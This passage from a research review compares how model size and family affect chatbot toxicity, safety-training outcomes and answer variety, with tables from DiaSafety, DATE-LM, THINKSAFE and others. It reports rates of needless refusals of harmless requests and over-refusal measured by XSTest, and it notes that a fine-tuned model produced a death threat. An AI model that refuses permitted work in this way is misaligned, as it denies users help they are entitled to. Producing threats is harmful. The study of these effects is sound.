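A larger model can also be less safe to begin with. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eight versions of the chatbots DialoGPT, BlenderBot and Plato-2. They built DiaSafety, a set of about 11,000 exchanges, and trained a classifier on it to recognise replies that are unsafe only in context, such as those that agree with a toxic message, ignore a user's distress or give unqualified medical advice. They generated ten replies to each test message, used Detoxify to find those that were unsafe in isolation, and ran their own classifier on the rest.

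| Chatbot | Unsafe in isolation | Agrees with toxic message | Overall unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, small | 7.5% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| DialoGPT, medium | 6.5% | 32.0% | 27.9% |
| DialoGPT, large | 6.7% | 35.9% | 28.5% |
| BlenderBot, small | 9.3% | 26.0% | 13.7% |
| BlenderBot, medium | 3.7% | 45.0% | 13.7% |
| BlenderBot, large | 9.4% | 32.3% | 14.6% |
| Plato-2, base | 18.2% | 8.7% | 18.0% |
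| Plato-2, large | 18.3% | 14.8% | 19.5% |

The largest version of each chatbot had the highest overall score, although the differences within BlenderBot and Plato-2 were small given the classifier's F1 score of 84 out of 100. The large version of DialoGPT was no more likely than the small one to write something unsafe in isolation, but it agreed with toxic messages more than twice as often. Measuring only openly toxic replies would not have shown this difference.

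Sun and colleagues suggest that larger models are over-confident, while smaller ones are more cautious and tend to give general replies. This is a guess, because they did not measure how general the replies were. If they are right, part of a small model's safety comes from its bland replies, and a remedy that made those replies more specific might also make them less safe. Xu and colleagues compared several chatbots without added safety measures and saw no direct correlation between safety and how engaging the chatbots were.

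Recent instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text when prompts provoke it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen as a stress test and counted 33.7% of responses from Llama 3.2 3B as toxic, compared with 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two Llama models belong to different releases, so size may not explain the gap.

Those rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found fairly low toxicity in most of the models it tested, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. Post-training is probably part of the reason. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer offensive messages with offensive replies, and that their instruction-tuned versions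 did so much less often.

#### Does filtering help larger models less?

*DATE-LM* removes exactly the unsafe fine-tuning examples, as a perfect filter would, so its results give an idea of the most that filtering could achieve. The table adds a third model and two other tests to the toxic chat results given earlier. Each cell gives the rate of unsafe responses after fine-tuning with the unsafe examples, then without them.

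| Model | Toxic chat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 9.3% → 4.7% | 74.0% → 62.0% | 38.7% → 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3% → 11.3% | 68.0% → 52.0% | 52.7% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% → 32.0% | 86.0% → 62.0% | 60.0% → 56.0% |

Clean data helped all three models on all three tests, but whether it helped the largest model less than the others depends on the test and the measure. On toxic chat, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had its unsafe response rate fall the most in percentage points (8.7) but the least in proportion to its starting rate (21%, compared with 49% for Pythia). By either measure, it improved more than the other two models on XSTest and less than them on JailbreakBench. Even with perfect filtering, it still gave unsafe responses to nearly a third of the toxic-chat prompts.

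Methods that use the training data in other ways also give mixed results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training text contributes most to toxic output and uses the estimates to train a model away from producing such output. When applied during fine-tuning, it reduced toxicity up to 2.1 times as much in Pythia-2.8B as in smaller models. The researchers used estimates from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia for Pythia-2.8B, so a developer may not need to repeat this compute-intensive step on the larger model. However, the smaller models were trained on a different corpus, which could also have affected the result.

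*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared ways of controlling Qwen models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Instructions in the prompt worked better as the models grew, while steering their internal activity worked less well. Fine-tuning improved up to 8 billion parameters but got worse at 14 billion. Steering also weakened with size when the goal was to reduce toxicity.

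The case for keeping some toxic text in pre-training may depend on model size. Li and colleagues got their most striking reductions in toxicity by steering a model with 1 billion parameters. If steering is less effective in larger models, the 4chan data might help less too. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on a much larger model.

#### Size and variety

Researchers have more often studied how a model's size affects the variety of its answers to one prompt, which is related to genericness but not the same. Their results appear to conflict. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that Claude 3 models and GPT-4o gave fewer than three distinct answers, on average, when asked the same thing ten times. The most varied answers came from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two of the smaller models. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that larger models' answers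 generally varied more in meaning than those of smaller models from the same family, though slightly less in wording.

The two findings are compatible if larger models repeat themselves more but give fewer bad answers. The second study measured "effective diversity", which counts only answers of acceptable quality, so a small model gets no credit for bad answers that differ from one another. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) separated the two effects and found that answers became better but less distinct as models grew. On its harder open-ended questions, medium-sized models such as Llama 8B and Qwen 14B had the best combination of quality and distinctness.

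Models of different sizes also commonly produce a narrower range of text than their training data contains. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared models' output with text from their training corpora. Olmo 3 7B's output was 33.0% less diverse than that text when it always picked the most probable token, 16.2% less when it sampled from the likelier tokens, and 12.0% less when it sampled from all of them. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed substantial gaps.

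More than half of Olmo's gap therefore depends on how the developer generates the text. But 12% remained even with unrestricted sampling, so a model trained on a more varied corpus would not necessarily reproduce all of that variety. The comparison doesn't measure how much of a change in the corpus would carry over to the model.

### Other model families

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether the same data suits different models. The paper covers models that reason before they answer. Training such a model to reason better can make it less safe, and developers often restore its safety by fine-tuning it on safe responses from a larger model. Lee and colleagues instead had each model write its own safe responses.

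The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and to refuse it. The model then wrote its reasoning and a refusal. It answered harmless requests as usual. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to remove unsafe responses, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without the added instruction. Unlike an inoculation prompt, this instruction called for good behaviour and changed the replies themselves.

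The researchers compared this with SafeChain, in which the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses to the same collection of prompts. The table's average failure rate combines harmful responses on three tests with needless refusals on XSTest. The last column shows only needless refusals, after training on a third kind of data that consists of immediate refusals with no real reasoning. The R1 models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, two built on Qwen and one on Llama.

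| Model | Failures, before | Failures, own responses | Failures, DeepSeek-R1's responses | Needless refusals, immediate-refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2% | 29.7% | 45.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 17.4% | 37.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6% | 5.1% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 3.0% | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.7% | 5.6% | 31.7% | 39.2% |
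| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 50.2% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 8.4% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 43.6% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% | 50.0% |

Training the models on their own responses made all nine safer. It cut the failure rate by 39% in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 72% to 83% in those with at least 4 billion parameters. The method relies on what the model has already learned about harm, so a more capable model may generate better training data.

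Training on DeepSeek-R1's responses made all three R1 models safer but made every Qwen3 model except the smallest less safe. After this training, the four largest Qwen3 models all had failure rates between 29% and 33%. One explanation is that imitation moves a model towards its teacher's level of safety, whether the model started below or above it. A developer who tested the data only on an R1 model would have missed the harm to most Qwen3 models.

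The effect of immediate refusals on harmless requests also varied with model family and size. Needless refusals became less common as Qwen3 models grew to 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, but they became more common as the R1 models grew.

Results can also differ widely between models of similar size. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 safety examples that a larger model wrote and another model selected. Training on it cut the failure rate by 65% in R1-Llama 8B but by only 13% in R1-Qwen 7B. The choice of base model seems to matter more here than the difference of a billion parameters.

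#### Why another model's replies can cost ability

Lee and colleagues also trained models on each other's responses. Training on responses from Qwen3 1.7B lowered R1-Qwen 1.5B's safety failure rate by 14.3 percentage points, but also lowered its scores on mathematics and science questions. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points on those questions after training on R1-Qwen 1.5B's responses. When a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model exchanged responses, both scored lower on reasoning. Safe replies can therefore still harm a model if it would not have written them itself.

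The researchers explain this with a measure of how far training data departs from what a model would write by itself. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of responses to a prompt and $\alpha$ the share of them that a safety filter accepts. Let $p^{+}$ be that distribution with the rejected responses removed. For any training responses $r$ that all pass the filter,

$$D(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

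Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term is the unavoidable divergence from making the model safe. The second is the extra divergence from using responses the model would not have chosen, and it is zero only if the training responses match the model's own safe ones.

Suppose a model gives a gentle refusal 15% of the time, a blunt refusal 5% of the time and a harmful answer the other 80%. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the first term is 1.6 using natural logarithms. The total is also 1.6 when the model is trained on its own refusals in their original proportions, but it is 3.0 when a teacher always writes the blunt refusal.

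The instruction to refuse also changes the proportions, so the method doesn't reach the minimum exactly. The researchers still found the resulting data much more predictable to the models than a teacher's data. For Qwen3 1.7B, its perplexity was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. They caution that low divergence doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model will perform.

Filtering the model's ordinary responses, without the instruction, did not reduce Qwen3 8B's failure rate, which was 21.3% after training, slightly higher than before. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, while one that it answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance. The training data therefore consists mostly of cases that the model already handles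 well.

#### Removing the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared safety data with and without reasoning, but they also changed the wording of the refusals. Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test by deleting the reasoning from the refusals in each model's own data and leaving the harmless examples unchanged.

The effect varied by model. The failure rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in R1-Qwen 7B, eliminating the benefit, and from 19.1% to 33.7% in R1-Llama 8B, eliminating most of it. But in Qwen3 0.6B, the failure rate fell slightly, from 29.7% to 27.0%. The paper's appendix describes the harm as consistent across the Qwen3 models, which conflicts with this result in the main text.

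Reasoning ability declined more consistently. Qwen3 4B's average score on mathematics and science questions fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, while Qwen3 0.6B's fell by two points. The researchers suggest that switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupts a habit the models had learned. If so, the written reasons help partly by preserving the format of the model's answers, regardless of what the reasons contain.

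#### The amount of safety data

Lee and colleagues' results also show that a method can look ineffective when its training set is small. SafePath trains a model to start its reasoning about a harmful request with the words "Let's think about safety first". With the original 400 examples, Qwen3 8B's failure rate barely changed, going from 19.6% before training to 20.7% after. When the researchers instead trained on the much larger set of prompts from their own method, SafePath lowered the rate to 11.5%.

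More examples don't make up for unsuitable ones, though. STAR-1's 1,000 examples lowered the same model's failure rate to 15.4%, while SafeChain's 40,000 raised it to 29.4%.

#### Harmless data and later training

Fine-tuning on harmless material also reduces safety more in some models than in others. *DataShield* (2026) found that training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen 2.5. Filtering out the riskiest 20% of examples reduced the damage, though there would have been little to reduce in Llama 3.

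Proprietary models can also produce toxic replies after fine-tuning on ordinary data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o mini produced a death threat after fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, and the researchers had not seen such output from the original model. The fine-tuned model still refused many harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals could have missed the change. Further training may therefore undo the gains from carefully prepared data.

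Classifiers also transfer poorly to new data. The most transferable conventional classifier that Cheruvu and colleagues tested had F1 scores of only 49 and 60 out of 100 on their two kinds of toxic conversation. A filter that works well on one corpus may miss much of the toxicity in another, even if the chatbot stays the same.

Similarity between replies, by contrast, extends across model families. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models' answers in several languages and found that in 245 of 253 pairs of models, the answers were more alike than people's were. Switching to another model family is therefore unlikely to restore much variety by itself. Training one model on another's replies may not add much either, although the study didn't test that.

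### The remedies side by side

The table lists the main tests of each remedy. "Not measured" means the researchers reported no measure of generic or evasive replies, or of toxic ones. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Tested by | Models and sizes | Toxic or unsafe replies | Generic or evasive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing high-entropy replies | Csaky and colleagues | One type of model, three corpora | Not measured | Variety rose or fell, depending on the corpus |
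| Filtering toxic pre-training text | Xu and colleagues | BlenderBot-style model, 400 million | Flagged replies fell from 15.9% to 5.8% before fine-tuning | Not measured |
| Filtering toxic pre-training text | Longpre and colleagues | General model, 1.5 billion | Toxic output fell by 18% to 52% | Not measured |
| Keeping toxic text, then applying a later remedy | Li and colleagues | OLMo, 1 billion | Usually lower than with clean data | Not measured |
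| Removing unsafe fine-tuning examples | *DATE-LM* | Pythia and Llama, 1 to 8 billion | Fell in all three models | Not measured |
| Replacing flagged replies with a change of subject | Xu and colleagues | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | Acceptable replies under provocation rose from 55% to 76% | Changed the subject in 66% of replies to Reddit threads |
| Replacing flagged replies, then preference training | Cheruvu and colleagues | BART, BlenderBot (400 million) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | Fell sharply, less so with a weak classifier | Not measured directly |
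| Replacing human replies with GPT-3.5's | Yin and colleagues | GIT, ALBEF and BLIP, 177 to 447 million | Toxicity fell by 74% to 94% | Distinct-1 rose in 23 of 30 comparisons |
| Adding rules of thumb | Kim and colleagues | Prost, 2.7 billion | More objections to toxic comments, but more replies flagged | Not measured |
| Self-written refusals with reasoning | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 and R1 models, 0.6 to 32 billion | Failure rate fell by 16% to 83% | Needless refusals stayed between 0.4% and 6.4% |
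| Labelling toxic pre-training text | Prabhumoye and colleagues | General models, 357 million to 8.3 billion | Toxic output fell by 60% to 70% with the "non-toxic" label | Not measured |
| Labelled toxic examples and adversarial DPO | Kim and Lee | Llama 2, 7 billion | Fell from 4.7% to 1.2% under provocation | Evasion in friendly chat fell from 9.4% to 2.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning data and checks on output | Thoppilan and colleagues | LaMDA, 2 to 137 billion | Unsafe replies fell by 48% to 60% | Specific replies rose by 28 to 31 percentage points |
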